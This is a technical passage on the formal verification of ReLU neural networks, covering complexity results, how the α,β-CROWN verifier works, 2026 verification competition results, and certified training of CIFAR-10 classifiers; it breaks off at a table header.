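A stricter limit on the networks might have made the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange showed that it remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They merged the two outputs above into a single number. For n variables it is

y = (sum of |x − ½| over all variables) − (sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses)

where |x − ½| stands for the two ReLUs of the repaired part. On the cube, y never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at an input that solves the puzzle. In the two-clause example, y is 1.5 at the solution (1, 0, 0) and 0.5 at both (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0).

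The problem also remains NP-hard when the network's weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

The single-output version also shows directly that local robustness is hard to verify. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the first always scores n/2 while the second scores y. The cube is an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around its middle point, where y is at most 0 and the first label wins. If the puzzle has no solution, the first label wins everywhere in the ball. If it has a solution, the two labels tie at that solution, which violates local robustness because the formula requires a strictly higher score. A verifier that handles only local robustness can therefore solve 3-SAT.

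A smaller radius does not remove the difficulty. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains a ball, however small. For an L∞ ball, this is because changing the weights and constants of the first layer can shrink the whole cube into a ball of any size. Reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the first-layer weights 100 times larger, and the resulting network is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Developers who want robustness try to avoid such networks.

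### Approximate answers

According to Froese and colleagues, Weng and others proved in 2018 that even approximating the maximal safe radius in polynomial time is hard for networks with one output and any number of layers.

Approximating the safe radius can be as hard as computing it exactly. This can be shown by having the two-label classifier first pass every input x through ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0 and sets higher values to 1. If the puzzle has a solution, the nearest violation is then exactly 0.5 from the middle of the cube, and if it has none, there is no violation at any distance. An algorithm that always estimated the safe radius to within a factor of a million would therefore solve 3-SAT.

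Fast methods can still compute correct lower bounds on the radius, as Szegedy and colleagues did by multiplying bounds for each layer. But unless P = NP, for any given factor, every such method underestimates the radius for some networks by at least that factor.

### Where the time goes

The difficulty comes entirely from the signs of the ReLU inputs. Once a verifier has fixed them all, the network is a linear function, and verifying it is easy. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or up to about 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Sälzer and Lange also note that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and weights the network has.

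The number 2ᵏ is an upper limit, and many combinations are impossible. In the largest SAT ReLU networks, with 100 variables and 500 clauses, 600 of the 700 ReLUs are unstable. But setting each of the 100 variables to 0 or 1 determines the output of every ReLU, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ cases rather than 2⁶⁰⁰.

A network with fewer inputs also has fewer possible combinations of ReLU states. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. In five dimensions, 50 boundaries create at most about 2.4 million regions, while 50 independent choices would give 10¹⁵. Repeating this count over the six layers of an ACAS Xu network gives at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, which is far fewer than 10⁹⁰ but still far too many to list. This bound helps little for a network that reads the 784 pixels of a digit.

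P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, so exact verification could still be much faster than trying every case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, holds that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since the network has one input per variable, the worst-case time for exact verification would then grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

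### Worst cases and ordinary networks

All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. They don't show how many networks are hard to verify, or whether a particular one is. The ACAS Xu problems belong to an NP-hard family, yet the best current tools solve them all. Unlike the network for a 3-SAT formula, a trained network isn't built to be hard to verify.

Results on image classifiers are mixed. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University posed 10,000 local robustness questions about each of six networks that their developers had trained to be verifiable. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which searches cases by branch and bound, settled 95% of the questions within 1,000 seconds each and timed out on the remaining 2,994. Kaulen then selected 60 questions for the competition, including 18 that had timed out, and the best tool there settled 38 of the 60.

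The difficulty depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. Another competition benchmark, Relusplitter, replaces networks with equivalent ones that are harder to verify because some of their stable ReLUs have become unstable. This is possible because identities such as z = 5 + ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(5 − z) let a network compute the same function with two more ReLUs, both of which are unstable if z varies between 0 and 10. Developers can also do the opposite and train networks to have few unstable ReLUs.

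Faster computers help little in the worst case. If each additional unstable ReLU doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more in the same time. Better provers, human or artificial, face the same limit because NP-hardness applies to every algorithm. A better prover may well find short proofs for many networks that current tools cannot verify, but it cannot do so for all networks if some true properties have no short proof.

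For a fast verifier that gives up completeness, NP-hardness only means that it will sometimes report "unknown" about a property that holds.

### Undecidable questions

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time. Yudkowsky started in 2006 from the result that determining what an arbitrary program computes is undecidable. That result depends on programs that can run forever. A ReLU network performs a fixed number of steps, and a verifier can in principle check all 2ᵏ combinations of signs and stop, so verifying the network is decidable.

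For some other kinds of network, exact verification may not be decidable. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks with activation functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They proved that exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if an algorithm exists that can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open. Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for these networks. If the user accepts a small error in the output, the problem becomes NP-complete again. Bollig's notes also include an undecidability result for recurrent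 networks, which can read sequences of any length.

### The incompleteness argument of 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that does not depend on computing time at all. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes a single action of an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must satisfy. P(x) is the statement that the output complies. His theorem is that, for any fixed sound system of proof, there is a threshold above which no statement of this form has a proof:

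P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the system proves a statement of the form K(x) > n for some very large n. Then a short program can go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for that n, and print the x in it. The program needs to contain only the rules of the system and the number n, so its length grows only with the number of digits in n. For large n, the program is much shorter than n but still prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

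The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. It shows that the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" has no proof when n is large, but this is because of the second half. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that no fixed, consistent formal system can prove K(x) > n for large n, whatever x is. Verifying a system does not require proving that its input is complex. Suppose that the policy requires an aircraft to turn whenever another one is within a given distance, and that the sensor reading contains a million random digits. A computer can still prove P(x) by comparing the distance with the limit and checking the advisory. Hasan's remedy, attaching to each output a proof that it complies, also presupposes that such proofs exist.

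## The α,β-CROWN verifier: bounds, relaxations and case splits

Programs can verify many of the networks that people build, even though the problem is NP-hard. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, which Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops with researchers elsewhere. It computes a lower bound on the network's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If the bound is above zero for every rival, the network is locally robust around the given input. If the bound is too low, α,β-CROWN tightens it by adjusting two sets of numbers, α and β, and by splitting the problem into cases.

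A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show what each step contributes:

y = 0.5 − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1

Here y is the margin, and the certified region is the ball of radius 1 around x = 0. ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so the two terms cancel and y is 0.5 for every x. The network is therefore robust, and a verifier has to prove that y stays above zero. General-purpose verifiers do not check for such identities. They start by bounding each ReLU separately, and both ReLUs here are unstable.

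### Interval bounds

The cheapest method computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The input to the other ReLU lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2. To find the lowest possible y, the verifier takes the largest value of the term with a negative weight and the smallest value of the term with a positive weight:

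y ≥ 0.5 − 2·1 + 0 = −1.5

This bound is correct, but no single input attains it, because ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(2x) is 0 only when x is at most 0.

The same rule applies to a neuron with any number of inputs. For the lower bound, the verifier uses the lower end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, each layer adds more impossible combinations of values, so in an ordinary deep network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Developers can avoid this by training the network to keep the ranges narrow.

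### Linear bounds and their slopes

A better method bounds each neuron by linear functions of its input instead of constants, so that terms which depend on the same input can cancel. Zhang and others published it as CROWN in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and others published a closely related method, DeepPoly, in 2019. Suppose that the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then the output lies between two lines:

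αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the other ReLU, the lower line gives ReLU(2x) ≥ 2αx. Substituting both into the formula for y produces

y ≥ 0.5 − (x + 1) + 2αx = −0.5 + (2α − 1)x

The smallest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −0.5 − |2α − 1|.

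CROWN and DeepPoly fix the slope α at 1 if the range reaches further above zero than below it, and at 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the two lines small. In the example the range is symmetric about zero, and either slope gives a bound of −1.5, the same as interval arithmetic.

Every α between 0 and 1 also gives a correct bound, so α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimization used to train networks. In this example the best slope is one half, which cancels the terms in x and raises the bound to −0.5. If the search stops early, the bound is looser than it could be but still correct, so the verifier remains sound.

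In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU output by its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the verifier repeats the step until only the network's input remains. This gives a vector a and a constant c with f(x) ≥ a·x + c throughout the region, where f is the margin. For an L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

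a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

One such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the upper line for a hidden ReLU depends on its range, from l to u, and finding that range takes two more passes through the earlier layers. For networks with many hidden ReLUs, computing these ranges takes most of the time.

Several other tools, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich and PyRAT from the French research agency CEA, use zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and independent errors, each varying between −1 and 1. For a ReLU, the standard zonotope bounds the function between two parallel lines. Both lines have slope one half in the example, so zonotopes reach −0.5 without any search.

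### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of α can raise the bound above −0.5. For one unstable ReLU, the tightest convex set containing the graph between l and u is a triangle, bounded by the upper line, the line where the output is zero and the line where the output equals the input. A verifier that replaces each ReLU with its triangle can find the exact minimum of the relaxed problem by linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the example, that minimum is at x = 0, where the triangle for ReLU(x) allows values up to 0.5, although the true value is 0, and the triangle for ReLU(2x) allows 0. The minimum is therefore 0.5 − 2·0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

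In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much verifiers of this type could still improve. They put the existing methods into one framework and proved that its two main variants, which bound the problem from opposite sides, have the same optimum. They also solved the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For both normally and robustly trained networks, the exact solution did little to close the gap between the radius that fast verifiers could certify and the radius at which an attack found adversarial examples.

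Part of that gap might come from the attack, which can miss closer adversarial examples. But the experiment also found that the best bounds the triangle relaxation allows were nearly as loose as the fast bounds, so improving the arithmetic of such verifiers was unlikely to help much.

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh et al., 2019) relaxes small groups of ReLUs in the same layer together. In the example, let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). The two triangles allow f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = 0, which no input produces. A joint relaxation of both ReLUs includes the inequality f₂ ≥ 2f₁, so y = 0.5 − 2f₁ + f₂ is at least 0.5.

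Useful inequalities are hard to find. A group of k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, and a large network has an enormous number of groups, so verifiers consider only some of the small groups. α,β-CROWN now adds such inequalities, known as cutting planes, to its linear bounds. One of its components, BICCOS, derives them from cases the verifier has already finished. If the proof of one case depended only on the signs of a few ReLUs, no counterexample can have that combination of signs, and a single inequality excludes that combination from the remaining cases.

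### Branch and bound

Splitting on the sign of x solves the example. If x is between 0 and 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and y = 0.5 − 2x + 2x = 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, both ReLUs output zero and y is again 0.5. Since y is positive in both cases, the property holds.

Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. The verifier keeps a list of cases, which at first contains only the whole problem. It removes any case whose lower bound is above zero. For a remaining case, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the case into one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative, and computes new bounds for both. It stops when the list is empty, when a search finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. The choice of ReLU matters a great deal, so before splitting, verifiers estimate how much each candidate would raise the bound.

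Reluplex also splits ReLUs, but it solves the linear constraints exactly with the simplex method, one step at a time. α,β-CROWN only computes a bound for each case, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. Each bound is weaker than an exact solution, but the processor handles so many more cases that this approach has replaced exact solving in most leading tools.

### What β contributes

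In the example, the split divides the input range, so the verifier can continue with a shorter interval. In a deep network, a hidden neuron's input is positive on a complicated part of the input region, often with a slanted or bent boundary. A box cannot represent that part, and the formula with ε above takes its minimum over the whole box.

The same example shows the problem if the verifier splits on the input of ReLU(2x) but leaves the relaxation of ReLU(x) unchanged. In the case 2x ≥ 0, ReLU(2x) equals 2x and the bound becomes

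y ≥ 0.5 − (x + 1) + 2x = −0.5 + x

Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, the smallest value is −1.5, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this case. β-CROWN (2021) corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for moving a constraint into the quantity to be minimized. Since 2x is not negative here, subtracting β·2x for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid:

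y ≥ −0.5 + x − 2βx

Setting β = ½ cancels the terms in x and raises the bound from −1.5 to −0.5. The other case works the same way with the signs reversed. As with α, every permitted β gives a correct bound, and the verifier improves α and β together by gradient ascent.

The bound is still −0.5 because the first ReLU still has its old range. If the verifier recomputes that range using the split, the first ReLU becomes stable and the bound reaches 0.5. Recomputing the ranges for every case in a large network takes a lot of computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' account of a new component called Clip-and-Verify. It uses the splits to tighten these ranges and to discard parts of the region that need no further work. The developers claim that it reduced the problem size and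 running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Proves y > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | no |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | −1.5 | no |
| Linear bounds, slope ½ | −0.5 | no |
| Split on ReLU(2x), old range for ReLU(x), β = 0 | −1.5 | no |
| The same split with β = ½ | −0.5 | no |
| Split on the sign of x, new ranges | 0.5 | yes |

Once a case fixes the signs of all ReLUs, the best β gives the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete in principle, although the number of cases can grow exponentially. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to Gurobi as a mixed integer program. In this form each unstable ReLU gets an extra variable d that must be 0 or 1:

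ReLU(z) ≤ u·d and ReLU(z) ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 0, the output cannot exceed zero, and if d = 1, it cannot exceed z. Allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. These constraints use the bounds l and u, so the tighter bounds from α-CROWN also speed up Gurobi.

### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Anyone can propose a benchmark, which is a set of networks and specifications with a time limit for each question. The tool developers then vote on the benchmarks. In 2026, the 24 benchmarks that received votes from at least half of the participants formed the regular track, which had 3,373 questions. Six others formed an extended track, which had 245 questions.

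The organizers run all the tools on rented cloud computers that cost the same. Each team chooses a machine with either 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or fewer cores and one graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Speed within the time limit has not counted since 2025. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportional score. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080.

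### The results of 2026

Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the first five tools and two others.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
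| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions and also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. It had won in 2025 as well, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the tool without case splits that settled 92 of the ACAS Xu problems, as a baseline. It computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Splitting, cutting planes and better bounds account for much of the gap in proofs, although SuperSimple also has no results on some benchmarks. On the ACAS Xu problems, it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for the leading tools. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120, compared with 121,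 so bounds alone were nearly always enough there.

The share of benchmark questions a verifier solves does not predict how it will do on a new network. Many benchmarks are reused from year to year, so developers have had time to adapt their tools to them, and most teams tune their settings for each one. NeuralSAT, which combines linear bounds with the way SMT solvers learn from contradictions, runs without this tuning. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its questions. For the benchmarks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, Zhang's team removed every question that plain CROWN could prove, which makes these benchmarks harder than a random sample of test images.

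### Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University first entered their tool Vibecheck in 2026. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI system and accepting the code it writes largely without reading it. They built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the work in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

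Vibecheck combines published methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, zonotopes and mixed integer programming. Its developers describe only one part, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, as "maybe new". Vibecheck had the best score or tied for it on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, compared with 21 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of the 65-point gap between the two tools came from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

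Bak's group has developed its older verifier, nnenum, for years, and it came eleventh in the same competition. It runs without a graphics processor and took part in about half as many benchmarks, so its ranking is weak evidence of who writes better code. But Vibecheck came close to a tool whose components go back to a series of papers since 2018. A small team with an AI system built it in only two months, although the team included one of the field's most experienced developers.

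Bak also helps run the competition. The VNN-COMP website lists him as a general chair, he is an author of the 2026 results report, and he proposed or co-proposed three of the regular benchmarks. Zhang's team proposed seven. The organizers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the outcome.

The organizers recorded no wrong answer from Vibecheck on the regular track. This is limited evidence of soundness, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the proposer knew the answer in advance.

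### Scaling with network size

A larger network usually has more unstable ReLUs, each of which loosens the bound and adds a possible split. Kaulen's image classifiers, whose developers trained them to be verifiable, allow a fairly clean comparison. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of 10,000 queries for a seven-layer network and on 1,433 for a wider version, although the two networks classify nearly the same share of images correctly (83.5% and 85.4%).

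Memory is another limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* attributes the difficulty of scaling at least partly to the memory that verification algorithms need. For example, VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, takes 150,528 numbers as input, and each of its last three convolutional layers contains 100,352 ReLUs. Storing one linear bound in terms of the input for every ReLU in one of these layers requires about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The graphics processors in the competition have 24 gigabytes. A verifier must compute such bounds in batches, skip the ReLUs that it can bound with fewer resources, or accept looser bounds.

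The framework in that paper, CoVeNN, divides the verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones and passes each to an existing verifier. The general idea is to find an assumption about the values in the middle of the network, then prove separately that every input in the region leads to values that satisfy the assumption and that all such values lead to a correct output. The assumptions must be loose enough to prove for the first half and tight enough to be useful for the second, so CoVeNN refines them repeatedly.

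### Scaling with the number of inputs

If only a few inputs vary, the verifier can split the input region. Halving the five-dimensional region of an ACAS Xu property along every axis gives 32 boxes, and more ReLUs are stable in each. Halving the region around a CIFAR-10 image in the same way would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers therefore split on inputs for small controllers and on ReLUs for image classifiers.

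The number of inputs also affects the bound directly. The term subtracted in the lower-bound formula sums the absolute values of the coefficients, one for each input that may change. An L∞ ball allows every pixel to change in its worst direction at once, so thousands of tiny coefficients can together outweigh the margin.

Counterexamples are easier to find than proofs at this scale, because the tool can run the network on candidate inputs without bounding anything. The 2026 benchmark with the most inputs, from the aerospace company Collins, has 1.2 million. Four tools solved all six of its questions, and every answer was a counterexample.

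### Scaling with the radius

A larger radius lowers the bound directly and also makes more ReLUs unstable, as the ACAS Xu robustness checks showed. If x varies between −r and r in the example network, interval bounds give a lower bound of 0.5 − 2r, and linear bounds with the best slope give 0.5 − r. Interval bounds can therefore certify radii up to 0.25 and the best linear bounds radii up to 0.5, although the network is safe at every radius.

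For a real network the maximal safe radius is finite, and the hardest questions tend to lie near it. Well below it, a bound that takes little compute is enough to prove robustness, and well above it, an attack finds a counterexample quickly. The traffic-sign benchmark illustrates the upper end of this range, with five radii, from 1 to 15 steps of brightness, for each of nine images. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, mostly within a few seconds. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45, and nine remained open. The questions are in groups of five, probably ordered by radius, and eight of the nine open ones come first in their group.

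However, α,β-CROWN can time out less often at a larger radius when a separate network is trained for each radius. With seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks, it timed out on 134 of 10,000 verification queries at radius 8/255, compared with 658 at 2/255. The network trained for 8/255 is easier to verify, but it classifies only 57.2% of images correctly.

One benchmark tests whether a classifier for an indoor robot gives the same answer when its camera moves slightly, with radii as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, though a robot's camera usually moves much further than that.

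### Why the number of parameters misleads

The results of 2026 show that a network's number of parameters (its weights and constants) predicts little, although reports on verification often use it to describe scale.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
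| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved every question about the largest network and left more than a third open for transformers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. (ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions in about a second each, which no other tool came near.) The smallest network in the table was easy only for the two leading tools. None of the others solved more than nine of its 80 questions.

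Each lattice network consists of many separate paths, which the proposer, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, stacked into ordinary layers so that more tools could read them. Most of the 67 million weights are therefore zero, and the networks are effectively smaller than that count suggests. They also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small squares.

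VGG-16, which Bak proposed as a benchmark to test larger networks, has the most parameters of any network in the competition, at 138 million. But 103 million of them belong to a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs. Nearly all of the network's roughly 13.6 million ReLUs are in the convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights at every position in the image. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many ReLUs a verifier has to bound.

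The questions also differ greatly in difficulty, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Each ReLU in the first layer takes input from a 3×3 square of pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The effect spreads in later layers, but the certified region has at most three dimensions, one for each colour channel of the pixel.

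α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in between 9 and 26 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, when the average time limit was 1,200. Vibecheck proved one of these three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. Ladner and colleagues do not give the number of changed pixels for each question, but the slow ones probably allow the most. A statement that verifiers handle a network with 138 million parameters is therefore true for all 18 questions, and for most of them it describes a task that takes less than half a minute.

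## CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to be certifiable

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Even the best verifiers can almost never certify ordinarily trained classifiers on these test images at a useful radius. Certified training addresses this by changing the network rather than the verifier. It produced the six image classifiers used in the competition benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed.

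### Why ordinary networks get no certificates

Many ordinary networks are not robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network to copy a robust network's answers, but only on unaltered photographs. It classified 81.32% of the test images correctly. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at an L∞ radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under attack, the network classified only 0.52% of the images correctly, so no sound verifier could certify more than that at this radius.

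Adversarial training removes most of this weakness. For each training image, the program searches the ball around it for an altered image with a high loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and then trains the network on that altered image. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball.

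The resulting networks resist attacks but still get almost no certificates. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained seven-layer networks this way. They withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of the test images at radius 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, but these networks are probably robust around many images that the verifier could not certify.

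A variant of the small network from the previous section shows how a robust network can defeat a verifier:

y = 0.5 − 2t·ReLU(x) + t·ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1

The margin y is still 0.5 everywhere for any t, but interval bounds give only y ≥ 0.5 − 2t. This proves that the network is robust if t is below 0.25, but at t = 1 the bound is −1.5 and proves nothing. Ordinary training does not favor the smaller t, because t does not affect the outputs.

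### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training optimizes a provable bound, so it does prefer the smaller t. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins between the correct label y and its rivals:

L = ln(1 + sum of exp(−mᵢ) over all rival labels i), where mᵢ is the score of y minus the score of i

Interval-bound training uses the same formula but replaces each margin mᵢ with its interval lower bound over the ball. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss at the worst point in the ball. In the example, the ordinary loss is 0.47 for every t, while the interval loss falls from 1.70 at t = 1 to 0.47 as t approaches zero, so training on the interval loss shrinks t.

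Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, explained why it is safer to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss than a lower bound. An attack gives a lower bound, because it may miss the worst point. Minimizing that bound can steer training toward networks on which the attack is weak and underestimates the loss. Minimizing an upper bound instead steers training away from networks on which the bound is loose. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST digits using such an upper bound. It misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack with an L∞ radius of 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the best network has a certified accuracy of 98.53% at the same radius, so its error under attack is at most 1.47%.

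Interval-bound training, which Sven Gowal and others at DeepMind introduced in 2018, needs a careful schedule. Starting with the full radius makes the bounds so wide that training becomes unstable. Gowal's group increased the radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the training images, while shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

### Why the loosest bounds train best

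According to Melis and colleagues, networks trained on linear bounds have consistently done worse than networks trained on intervals, even though linear bounds are usually much tighter. Tighter bounds overestimate the worst case by less, so they should guide training better. Melis and colleagues report two explanations from earlier research.

One problem with tight bounds is that they change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes them hard to optimize. For example, the lower line that CROWN uses for an unstable ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1. If the input range is −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If a small change in the weights extends the range to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound jumps to −1. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

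The other explanation is that interval training makes interval bounds tight. How loose the bounds are depends on the weights, and training removes the combinations of weights that loosen them, as with t above. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, supports this explanation. For a network trained with interval bounds at 2/255, intervals alone certify 54.22% of the test images, and a complete verifier raises this only to 55.99%.

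Tightening only some of the bounds can still help. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, and its network reaches 57.11% on the same benchmark.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Interval training substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images because it removes combinations of weights that also help tell photographs apart. The interval-trained network in *CTBENCH* classifies only 67.49% of the unaltered test images correctly.

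MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and others published in 2024, is a compromise between adversarial and interval training:

L = (1 − w)·(loss at the adversarial example) + w·(interval loss)

At w = 0 this is adversarial training, and at w = 1 it is interval training. For weights in between, the loss may be larger or smaller than the true worst-case loss, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. This does not affect the certificates, because a verifier must prove each one after training.

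Small weights work best. Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar mixture on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply below a certain weight.

These mixtures depend on the strong verifiers described in the previous section. In *CTBENCH*, a network trained with STAPS, another method that combines attacks with intervals, has 77.05% standard accuracy at 2/255. For that network, intervals alone certify 0.72% of the test images, CROWN-IBP certifies 30.92%, and a complete verifier certifies 64.21%. A few years earlier, researchers could not practically have certified most of these images.

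### The state of the art in 2026

Kaulen trained the six networks for the competition with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracies, which come from Kaulen's runs of α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table counts timeouts as certified, which gives the highest accuracy a perfect verifier could certify for each network.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified at most |
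|---|---|---|---|---|---|
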